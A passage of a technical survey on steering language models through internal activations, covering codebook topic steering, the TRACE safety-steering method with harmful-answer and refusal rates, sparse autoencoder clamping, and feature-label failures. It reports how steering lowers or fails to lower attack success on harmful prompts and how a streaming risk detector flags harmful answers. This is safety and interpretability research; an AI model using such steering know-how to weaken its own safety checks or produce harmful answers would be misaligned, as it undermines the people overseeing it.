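In the steered texts, the prompt often took on a meaning that fit the topic. After "The war was fought", the unsteered text was about the First World War, but with video-game codes on, the "war" became a critically acclaimed game. After "The team won", the unsteered text was about a Grand Prix, but with song codes on, the team won a Grammy for best gospel album. Although the codes were on from the first token, the topic often appeared only many words later, at a point where it made sense.

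The one-layer TinyStories model responded more strongly, even with the milder intervention:

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 2.5% | 65% |
| Slide | 2.5% | 95% |
| Friend | 42.5% | 75% |
| Flower | 0% | 90% |
| Fire | 2.5% | 100% |
| Baby | 0% | 90% |
| Princess | 40% | 87.5% |

In a short summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues write that activating a concept's code produces text about that concept "most of the time". This is true for every TinyStories topic. In the larger model, it is true for all four topics only when the intervention replaces all the codes. The milder intervention produced on-topic text more than 50% of the time only for video games.

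### What the word counts measure

A text counts as "about" a topic if it contains a word from a short list. The list for video games is just "game", so an article about a baseball game would count. The football list includes "goal", "player", "trophy" and "league", which apply to many other sports, and the film list includes "media". The princess list includes "king", so if the classifier also matched parts of words, "looking" and "making" would count.

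Loose word lists inflate the figures both before and after steering, so they alone can't explain an increase from 2.5% to 75%. The word "game" was rare in unsteered text, and steering clearly made it common. But word counts don't show whether a text is about video games or sport, or whether it stays on its topic or mentions it only once.

The samples also seem small. Every percentage in both tables is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the count under the milder intervention rises from 11 texts to 17 for films and from 8 to 13 for songs. These increases could easily be due to chance. The increases for football and video games, and all four increases when every code is replaced, are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

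Tamkin and colleagues give no fluency score for the steered texts, so the stronger intervention's effect on fluency is unknown. They remark that the TinyStories generations "are often incoherent", although the topics mostly enter them grammatically. In one story steered towards "slide", a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, thinks about how to use the slide, and asks its mother for help. A 21-million-parameter model might write something like this even without steering. Measuring how much of the incoherence comes from the codes would require scoring steered and unsteered texts from the same model.

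In the 2023 version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues try to control only the topic of natural text, and leave sentiment, style and logical flow to future work. In the abstract of the 2024 ICML version, they add that activating codes can also guide pronoun gender, but they give no figures. Pronoun gender is harder to control in one respect, because the model has to change particular words and keep the rest of the sentence intact, whereas a topic can come up anywhere. But it is easier to measure, because counting pronouns doesn't require a loose word list.

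### TRACE: a code that selects an edit

A codebook trained alongside a frozen model leaves the model's accuracy intact, but writing its codes into the activations would introduce approximation errors. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these errors by using a code to choose an edit and then applying the edit to the original activation.

TRACE (Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing) is meant to stop a chat model from giving harmful answers. It uses the design of CLVQ-VAE, the cross-layer codebook described in the previous section, with 800 codes. Garg and colleagues trained separate versions for Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM3 8B on each of two sets of safety-labeled responses, WildGuard and S-Eval. An extra training loss pushes harmful and safe responses toward different codes.

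Each code then gets a harmfulness score. Suppose code $c$ appears in $N_c$ training responses, of which $H_c$ are harmful, and let $r$ be the share of harmful responses overall. TRACE first computes

$$p_c = \frac{H_c + 10r}{N_c + 10},$$

which stays close to $r$ for rare codes. It then rescales $p_c$ to a score $s_c$ between −1 and 1, with zero at $p_c = r$. Above that point, $s_c = (p_c - r)/(1 - r)$. For example, if half of all responses are harmful and a code appears in 10 responses, 9 of them harmful, then $p_c = (9 + 5)/20 = 0.7$ and $s_c = 0.4$. Codes with a positive score count as harmful and the rest as benign.

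One part of TRACE detects risk. A small recurrent network reads each token's activation along with information about its code, and outputs a hazard $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The running risk is

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 - q_i),$$

so hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 at the first two tokens give a risk of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. The risk can only rise, and the system can stop the answer when it crosses a threshold. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, this detector beat an earlier one called Kelp in five of six comparisons during generation. The codes contributed little to this. For Qwen on WildGuard, F1 was 0.837 with the codes and 0.844 without them.

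TRACE's steering doesn't depend on the running risk. It leaves the prompt and the first generated token unchanged. For each later token, it finds the code closest to the token's activation and steers only if that code is harmful. For a harmful code $h$, TRACE looks up the benign code $b$ whose mean activation is closest to that of $h$ and takes the difference between the two means, $\Delta_h = \mu_b - \mu_h$. This is a difference-of-means vector, with codes defining the two groups.

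TRACE then rotates the activation $x$ towards $\Delta_h$ without changing its length. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\hat x$ and $\hat\Delta_h$ are the two vectors scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$x' = \|x\| \left[ \frac{\sin((1-\alpha_h)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat x + \frac{\sin(\alpha_h\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat\Delta_h \right], \qquad \alpha_h = \lambda\,\frac{s_h}{\max_j s_j}.$$

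The fraction $\alpha_h$ sets how much of the angle to cover, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If $\alpha_h = 0.5$ and $\Delta_h$ points along $(0, 1)$, the activation $x = (2, 0)$ turns 45 degrees to about $(1.41, 1.41)$.

The edit is therefore continuous, although the choice of code is discrete. The code determines whether to edit, which stored direction to use and how large the edit is relative to others, but TRACE never writes a codebook vector into the model. The result also depends on the exact activation and on $\lambda$, which can take any value. At the boundary between two codes, a tiny change in the activation can switch the edit on or off, or change its direction.

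Garg and colleagues also tried adding $\Delta_h$ instead of rotating, with the same scaling by strength and harmfulness. With a large enough multiplier, addition came close to rotation. For Qwen on the WildGuard validation prompts, addition at strength 4 left 45.5% of answers harmful and rotation at strength 0.5 left 41%, with about the same amount of repetition in the text.

### How well the selected edits work

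The next table gives the main results. Attack success is the share of answers that a separate classifier judged harmful, counting only prompts that originally produced a harmful response. The refusal columns cover prompts whose original response was safe.

| Model and prompts | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, TRACE | Refusals, unsteered | Refusals, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, WildGuard | 87.3% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
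| Qwen3 8B, S-Eval | 63.4% | 6.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 85.4% | 59.2% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, S-Eval | 76.6% | 11.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| InternLM3 8B, WildGuard | 84.1% | 43.5% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| InternLM3 8B, S-Eval | 79.5% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

TRACE hardly changed the refusal rates, unlike the other steering methods that Garg and colleagues tested. Adding a single "refusal" direction lowered attack success to zero for every model, but raised refusals from 24.9% to 96.5% for Qwen on WildGuard. In the same setting, conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a refusal direction only if the prompt meets a learned condition, lowered attack success to 27.8% and raised refusals to 49.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of using codes, because TRACE differs from the other two methods both in the directions it uses and in how it chooses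 when to steer.

A prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly was a stronger baseline. On WildGuard, it matched TRACE's attack success rate of 59.2% for Llama, although refusals rose from 30.9% to 35.6%. For Qwen, its attack success rate of 28.9% was slightly better than TRACE's, but refusals rose from 25.0% to 32.6%.

### What the edits do to the text

Text can deteriorate while the refusal rate stays stable. Garg and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a garbled answer counted as a non-refusal. They also measured repetition, using the share of three-word sequences in an answer that are distinct and giving obviously broken text a score of zero. On harmful validation prompts, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.93 at the weakest setting they tried, $\lambda = 0.25$, and between 0.39 and 0.68 at the strengths they chose for the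 main results.

Llama on WildGuard had the lowest score, 0.39, and also the smallest reduction in attack success from TRACE. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in attack success may come from degraded text rather than safer answers. Three of the six chosen settings failed one of the quality limits the researchers had set for using a stronger edit.

Steering damaged safe answers less, but it still broke some. Of 200 answers that were originally safe, between 11 and 26, depending on the setting, passed a basic quality check before steering and failed it afterwards. Scaling the edit by the harmfulness score limits this damage. When Garg and colleagues instead gave every harmful code the same weight for Qwen on WildGuard, attack success at $\lambda = 0.5$ fell from 41% to 17%, but the number of newly broken safe answers rose from 10 to 30.

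In a run with Qwen on the WildGuard test prompts, TRACE edited most of the responses that were originally safe (1,081 of 1,441), but changed only about 11% of their tokens, compared with about 63% for originally harmful responses. All of the prompts come from two English-language safety benchmarks, so the effect on tasks such as translation or programming is untested.

Each TRACE edit starts from one code and aims at another, so TRACE can keep a log that people can inspect. Garg and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to name the 800 codes of the Qwen version trained on WildGuard, and it produced consistent names for 422 of them. The most common edit from a code labelled harmful to one labelled benign went from "Instructional guides for cyberattacks and data exploitation" to "Information request refusal". Most of the log is harder to read because both codes had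 names in only 7.9% of the 462,924 edits.

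## Sparse autoencoder features and the ways to intervene on them

The units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are continuous, unlike the discrete codes TRACE uses to select its edits. Like TRACE's codebook, an SAE is a separate network trained on the activations of a frozen model. It represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, each scaled by its own strength.

### From an activation to a few features

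An SAE has two layers. For each feature $i$, the encoder computes a strength $z_i$ from the activation $h$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Training sets the encoder vectors $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the biases. The function $\sigma$ turns low values into zero, so most features are off at any given token.

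An SAE usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Recovering 131,072 unknown numbers from 512 known ones is possible only if nearly all of the unknowns are zero.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

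$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. It includes the length of each direction because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation afterwards, so a low loss doesn't show that the model uses the features.

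In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead units, also a problem in codebooks, made up about 2% of the features in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest. Wider SAEs have smaller reconstruction errors, but *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* cites evidence that the error levels off above zero.

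### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The earliest ones for language models use a ReLU along with the penalty above. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an unwanted effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with true strength $s$ and a direction of length 1. The SAE then minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. This is below $s$ because lowering $z$ slightly from $s$ reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

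A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Because $k$ fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Selecting these values resembles choosing $k$ codes in a codebook layer, except that each selected feature keeps its own strength.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and keeps only values that reach it:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(v_i) = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } v_i \ge \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

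Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this version. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, its loss counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The penalty is then no larger for a strong feature than for a weak one, so it doesn't push training to shrink strong features. But a count has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one, much as codebook training does.

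Suppose the encoder computes −0.4, 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 for four features before applying $\sigma$. A ReLU keeps the last three values, TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 3.0, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps 1.5 and 3.0. The decoder works the same way in all three cases, so the same steering operations apply.

### Why steering uses the decoder vector

Each feature has an encoder vector $w_i$, which detects the feature in an activation that also contains others, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature contributes to the activation. When feature directions overlap, the vector that best detects a feature differs from the one the feature contributes.

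Suppose there are only two features, A with direction $(1, 0)$ and B with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of an activation with $(1, 0)$ is $z_A + 0.6\,z_B$, so it depends on B as well as A. The dot product with $(1, -0.75)$ is exactly $z_A$, because this vector is orthogonal to B's direction. But adding $(1, -0.75)$ to an activation raises A by about 1.56 and lowers B by about 0.94. To raise A alone, a user has to add $(1, 0)$.

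Jørgensen and Hansen argue more generally that a detector may be shaped partly by what it has to ignore, so they don't expect encoder vectors to be clean representations of concepts. They use decoder vectors instead, as Templeton and colleagues did.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds depend on its size. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the SAE with 1 million features, two related features in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven narrower ones in the SAE with 34 million. This is called *feature splitting*. Because of it, a feature used for steering may cover only part of the concept a user has in mind.

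Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features. The SAE can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

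*Absorption* is a related problem, in which a specific feature partly replaces a general one. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of a "city" direction $c$ and a "Paris" direction $p$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each would activate both with strength 1, giving a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. A single feature that points along $c + p$ gives the same reconstruction with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours a Paris feature that includes the "city" direction, and a city feature that stays off for Paris. TopK and penalties that count active features also favour this solution, because it uses one active feature instead of two.

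The city feature would then seem to detect cities in general but fail to activate on some of them, which wouldn't be clear from its label. Setting it to zero would have no effect on a text about Paris, and steering with the Paris feature would also push the text towards cities in general.

### The operations and their formulas

The simplest operation is *additive steering*, which adds a fixed multiple of feature $f$'s direction to the activation. *Clamping* replaces the feature's current strength $z_f$ with a chosen value $\alpha$. The table gives the new activation for each operation.

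| Operation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction | $h + \alpha\, d_f$ |
| Clamp to $\alpha$ | $h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$ |
| Set to zero (ablation) | $h - z_f\, d_f$ |
| Multiply the strength by $m$ | $h + (m - 1)\, z_f\, d_f$ |
| Clamp every feature in a set $F$ | $h + \sum_{f \in F} (\alpha_f - z_f)\, d_f$ |

The formula for clamping follows from the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used. They first split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves, $e = h - \hat h$. They then replaced $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and ran the decoder again. Every other term in the decoder's sum stays the same, so the new reconstruction is

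$$\hat h' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \ne f} z_i\, d_i + \alpha\, d_f = \hat h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

Finally, they added the error back:

$$h' = \hat h' + e = \hat h + e + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

Clamping is therefore additive steering with a multiplier that varies from token to token. The rest of the SAE cancels out, so the encoder is needed only to compute $z_f$. Clamping to $\alpha$ is the same as adding $\alpha d_f$ only when the feature is off. For example, if the feature has strengths of 0, 4 and 8 on three tokens, clamping to 6 adds 6, 2 and −2 times $d_f$, so all three end at 6. Adding $6d_f$ to each would give 6, 10 and 14.

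The strength $\alpha$ can also be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's, which goes further than removing the feature.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests multiplication as an alternative, because additive steering may put the model in states that it would never reach by itself. Multiplication affects only tokens where the feature is already active, so it can't introduce a new topic. Another suggestion is to remove the activation's whole component along a direction. For a direction of length 1, this gives

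$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_f)\, d_f.$$

Unlike setting the feature to zero, it also removes whatever other features contribute along the same direction.

### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their strengths at one token are 1.4, 0.2 and 1, so the reconstruction is

$$1.4\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(0, 1) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1).$$

We assume for now that this matches the activation exactly. Clamping the third feature to 6 adds $(6 - 1)(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ and moves the activation to $(5, 5)$.

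The strengths of the first two features in the sum are still 1.4 and 0.2, but the model's later layers receive only the activation, not these strengths. If a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, the first feature's reading rises from 2 to 5 and the second's from 1 to 5. These increases come from the overlap between the directions. The third direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second, so a push of 5 along it raises the first reading by 3 and the second by 4. Directions in a real model usually overlap much less, but there are many more of them, so the resulting harm has to be measured.

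The clamp also doesn't guarantee that the encoder would compute a strength of 6 from the new activation, because the point $(5, 5)$ also equals 5 times the first direction plus 5 times the second, with none of the third.

### What is lost without the error

Some procedures put the edited reconstruction into the model without restoring the error. The new activation is then

$$\hat h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f - e.$$

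In the example, suppose the true activation was $(2.3, 1.1)$, so the SAE's reconstruction error was $(0.3, 0.1)$. The same clamp gives $(5.3, 5.1)$ if the error is added back and $(5, 5)$ if it isn't. Without the error, even clamping the feature to its current strength of 1, which should change nothing, removes $(0.3, 0.1)$ from the activation.

This loss affects every edited token, regardless of steering strength. With the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, it could remove up to 35% of the variance in the activations. The codebook experiments with frozen networks had the same problem. An experiment that doesn't add the reconstruction error back needs a control run that inserts the unedited reconstruction, because comparing steered text only with the original model's text would mix the feature's effect with that of the error.

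### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of feature steering comes from the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its features activates strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

When "Scaling Monosemanticity" clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength at every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature was normally off in these conversations, so by the derivation above, the clamp in effect added the same large vector at every token. Anthropic later put a steered version online briefly as "Golden Gate Claude".

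Clamping other features changed how the model interpreted code. Clamping a feature for code errors to three times its maximum made the model report an error for a program that had none. Clamping the same feature to −5 times its maximum made the model give the output that a buggy program would have produced if the bug were fixed. Clamping a feature for addition to five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

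These are selected examples, so they don't show how often feature steering works. The feature's label is also inexact. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time when the feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that it also activated weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions. Its strongest activations were almost all on text about the bridge, though, and the intervention raised the feature's activation far above even those levels.

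### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Each SAE works at the place in the model where it was trained, so the available SAEs limit the choice of layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so the SAE takes less compute to train and run. The residual stream also collects the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model spreads one feature over several of them. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B because they expected steering to work well in the second half of the model. They then tested the method on layer 17 to see whether it also worked at an earlier layer.

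Both groups clamp the feature at every token, and Jørgensen and Hansen include the marker that opens the text. Clamping every token is simple, but it changes how the model reads the question as well as how it answers. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own experiments and suggests steering only the response. Zhu and Zhu's results also suggest that steering fewer tokens can be enough.

Features differ in scale, which makes the steering strength harder to choose. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of a feature's maximum activation in the training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required activations outside the observed range, which they suspect is because related features are usually active together, while steering changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one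 token repeated over and over. In later tests of 29 features, Anthropic found that factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge. If the units are the same, the Golden Gate demonstration was well outside this range.

Jørgensen and Hansen choose the strength separately for each feature. They try 20 values from 100 to 575 and generate 20 responses with each. They pick the value rated best on some of the responses, then score it on the others. These are raw feature strengths, so they can't be compared with strengths given as multiples of a maximum.

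To collect data on many steering vectors, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) scales up each vector until the model's cross-entropy loss rises by 0.5. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the typical probability the model gives to the actual next token falls to about 61% of its former value ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$). Different vectors then disturb the model by a similar amount, although one may change the topic and another may break the grammar.

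### Vectors aimed at an effect: SAE-TS

Steering along a feature's direction may not produce the concept that the feature detects. In SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), Chalnev and colleagues therefore use the SAE to measure how a steering vector changes the text, and then build a vector for the effect they want.

A vector's effect is measured by generating text with and without it, running both sets of text through the model again up to the SAE's layer, and computing the average strength of every feature in each set. The effect $y$ is a list of the differences between the two averages, with one number per feature. The measurements on Gemma 2 2B used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12.

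They repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer, and fitted a linear model that predicts the effect of any vector $x$:

$$\hat y = xM + b.$$

Each column $M_j$ describes how the predicted effect on feature $j$ depends on the steering vector. Of all vectors with the same length, the one that points along $M_j$ has the largest predicted effect on that feature. SAE-TS starts from this direction and subtracts another:

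$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The second term is meant to limit side effects. A steering vector of zeros changes nothing, so a perfect linear model would have $b = 0$. In practice, $b$ probably captures changes that many steering vectors cause regardless of their direction. The vector $Mb$ points towards those changes, so subtracting it moves the steering vector away from them.

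In tests on Gemma 2 2B, SAE-TS gave the best balance of topic and coherence for seven of nine targets, compared with difference-of-means vectors and plain SAE directions. However, it can target only features that the SAE contains, and collecting its data requires generating text for thousands of vectors. It also makes linear predictions, although a model responds nonlinearly to strong steering. For example, at strengths above 160, a vector for London narrowed the output to fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.

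### Choosing several features from labelled examples

Because of feature splitting, a single feature may be too narrow for a behaviour such as writing in a positive tone. Several methods therefore combine many features. They usually compare the features' strengths on examples that show the behaviour with those on examples that don't, score each feature by the difference, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write the resulting vector as

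$$v = \sum_{f \in F^+} \bar z_f^{\,+}\, d_f \;-\; \sum_{f \in F^-} \bar z_f^{\,-}\, d_f, \qquad h' = h + \lambda v.$$

Here $F^+$ contains the selected features that are more active on the wanted examples, and $\bar z_f^{\,+}$ is a feature's mean strength on those examples. $F^-$ and $\bar z_f^{\,-}$ have the corresponding meanings for the unwanted examples. The steering strength $\lambda$ scales the whole vector.

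A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature helps steer the model. Liu and colleagues tried four scoring rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, using 100 to 1,500 features. As they added features, the success rate rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of these random sets steered Gemma better than the top 100.

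They attribute part of this to splitting, which can give one fragment of a concept a high score and a similar fragment a low one. To correct for this, they add features whose directions are close to those of high-scoring features, and weight each by its cosine similarity to the nearest high-scoring feature. This improved the success rate in every comparison they report, though often by only a point or two. A vector built from a hundred or more features is also harder to interpret than a single direction.

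CorrSteer, a method from 2025, scores features by how well the model performed rather than by contrasting texts. The model first answers a set of questions, and each answer gets a score $y$, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. CorrSteer then computes the correlation between this score and each feature's strength while the model was generating the answer:

$$r_f = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_f,\, y)}{\mathrm{sd}(z_f)\;\mathrm{sd}(y)}.$$

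It steers with the features that correlate most strongly with correct answers. This requires a way to score answers, but no pairs of contrasting texts. However, a feature that correlates with correct answers might not cause them. For example, if easy questions tend to have short answers, a feature for short answers would correlate with success even if turning it up didn't help with hard questions.

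*SAE-SSV* (2025) uses labelled examples to choose features and to learn how far to move them. It first trains several linear classifiers on the examples' feature strengths to find the small set of features that matters for the task. It then learns a change $\Delta_f$ for each selected feature $f$, with a training objective that moves the activations towards the target class and also tries to preserve the quality of the generated text. The decoder turns these changes into a single vector $\sum_f \Delta_f d_f$, which can only combine directions from the SAE. Like difference-of-means vectors, the method needs labelled examples for every behaviour.

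### Gradient search over sparse features

The methods described so far fix their directions before the model receives a prompt. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) instead adjusts the feature strengths for each response. Also unlike those methods, it intervenes on the queries that attention heads use to select which earlier tokens to draw on, and it trains a separate SAE for each head.

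For each type of output, they average the feature strengths over labelled examples to get a *prototype* $c_k$. In one task, the model has to write a path through a grid with walls, and the types are short, long and safe paths (a safe path stays away from walls). The model first writes an answer as usual. The encoder turns the queries from that answer into a list of strengths $z$, and the method measures how close this list is to the target prototype $c_T$:

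$$P_T = \frac{\exp(-\|z - c_T\|^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z - c_j\|^2)}.$$

It then changes $z$ in small steps that increase $\log P_T$, stopping when the gradient becomes very small. Finally, it decodes the new strengths and puts the result into the model. Working out the gradient shows what each step does:

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_j P_j\, c_j\Big).$$

Each step moves the strengths towards the target prototype $c_T$ and away from a weighted average of all the prototypes. As $P_T$ approaches 1, that average approaches $c_T$ and the steps shrink to zero, so an answer that already resembles the target is steered less.

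With only two types, the gradient simplifies to $2(1 - P_T)(c_T - c_{\mathrm{other}})$. Its direction is the difference between the two types' means in feature space, which is the same for every input, so the search determines only how far to move. With three types, as in the grid task, the direction can also vary between inputs.

Editing a head's queries changes only the weights it gives to existing values, so its output remains a weighted average of those values. Adding a vector to the residual stream is less constrained because it can move an activation anywhere. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered both at layer 17 with a fixed strength, the residual-stream edit changed later layers' activations ten to a hundred times as much as the query edit. However, their published algorithm inserts the decoded queries without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, so even an answer that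 needed no steering would change slightly.

### Strength that adapts to each token: DSAS

A clamp already adapts to the current strength of one feature, but it pushes hardest where that feature is absent. This is wrong for a goal like reducing toxicity, where most tokens need no change. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), adds a separate gate that decides how much steering each token gets. If $T(h)$ is the activation after some steering method, and $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1, DSAS outputs

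$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

For additive steering, $T(h) = h + \alpha d$, and the formula reduces to

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha\, d.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a token with a gate value of 0.05 gets a steering strength of 0.2, and one with a gate value of 0.9 gets 3.6. This gate sets a continuous strength for each token, whereas CAST turns steering on or off based on the prompt.

The gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one for each layer they steer, using texts that show the unwanted behaviour and neutral texts that steering should leave unchanged. They train on the average activation of each text because they have no labels for single tokens, but they apply the gate to one token at a time. If a layer carries little information about the behaviour, its gate stays near 0.5 and every token gets about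 half the push, so they suggest skipping layers where the classifier is inaccurate.

In another version, they trained the gate and the steering function together. Without further constraints, training pushed the gate close to 1 everywhere, which is the same as having no gate. They fixed this by penalizing any change to the activations of neutral texts.

The DSAS paper describes the method with difference-of-means vectors and other methods that don't use SAEs, but the formula works equally well with a clamped feature. The new activation is $h + g(h)(\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$, where the gate $g(h)$ determines whether a token needs steering and $\alpha - z_f$ is how far the feature is from its target.

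## Why a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

A user who wants a model to write about coffee will usually look for a feature labelled "coffee" and increase its strength. Most of these labels come from another language model, which reads passages where the feature was strongly active and describes what they have in common. A score then records how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other passages. This procedure does not test how changing the feature's strength affects the output.

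The argument for steering with a feature that detects a concept depends on several steps, any one of which can fail while the others hold. For a coffee feature, the steps are that the feature is active when the text is about coffee, that its decoder direction then carries "coffee" to the later layers as part of the activation, and that those layers respond by making text about coffee more likely. If all of these hold, raising the feature's strength should make the model write about coffee. Tamkin and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they chose topic codes by how often the codes were active in texts on a topic.

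### Labels that miss what a feature responds to

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Under the definition they adopt, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Labels based on activations address only the first condition.

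The basic results held up. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering also worked with some abstract features. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story.

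Other features had misleading labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering changed the word but not the subject, so the feature seems to represent a string of letters. A "Morocco" feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

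Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. Five features in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label. After rescaling, the matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets of terms. Three features in different layers all had the label "references to coffee", but their activation patterns and effects on the output differed.

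These examples were selected, so they show that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are. Most of the argument still holds, because the "coff" feature did control the token it was active on, and a more accurate label would have predicted its effect.

### Features that lead to a different word

Even a feature with an accurate label can steer badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer-8 feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately produced a sentence about a teacher, and raising it strongly produced "school" repeatedly, with an occasional "primary school". The feature marks the current word as "primary", and later layers use that information to predict what comes next. Raising it has much the same effect as placing the word "primary" just before the text.

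A layer-22 feature behaved differently. It promoted the word "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. But the tokens that activated it most were not forms of "hair", so someone who searched for a hair feature by looking at those tokens would have missed it.

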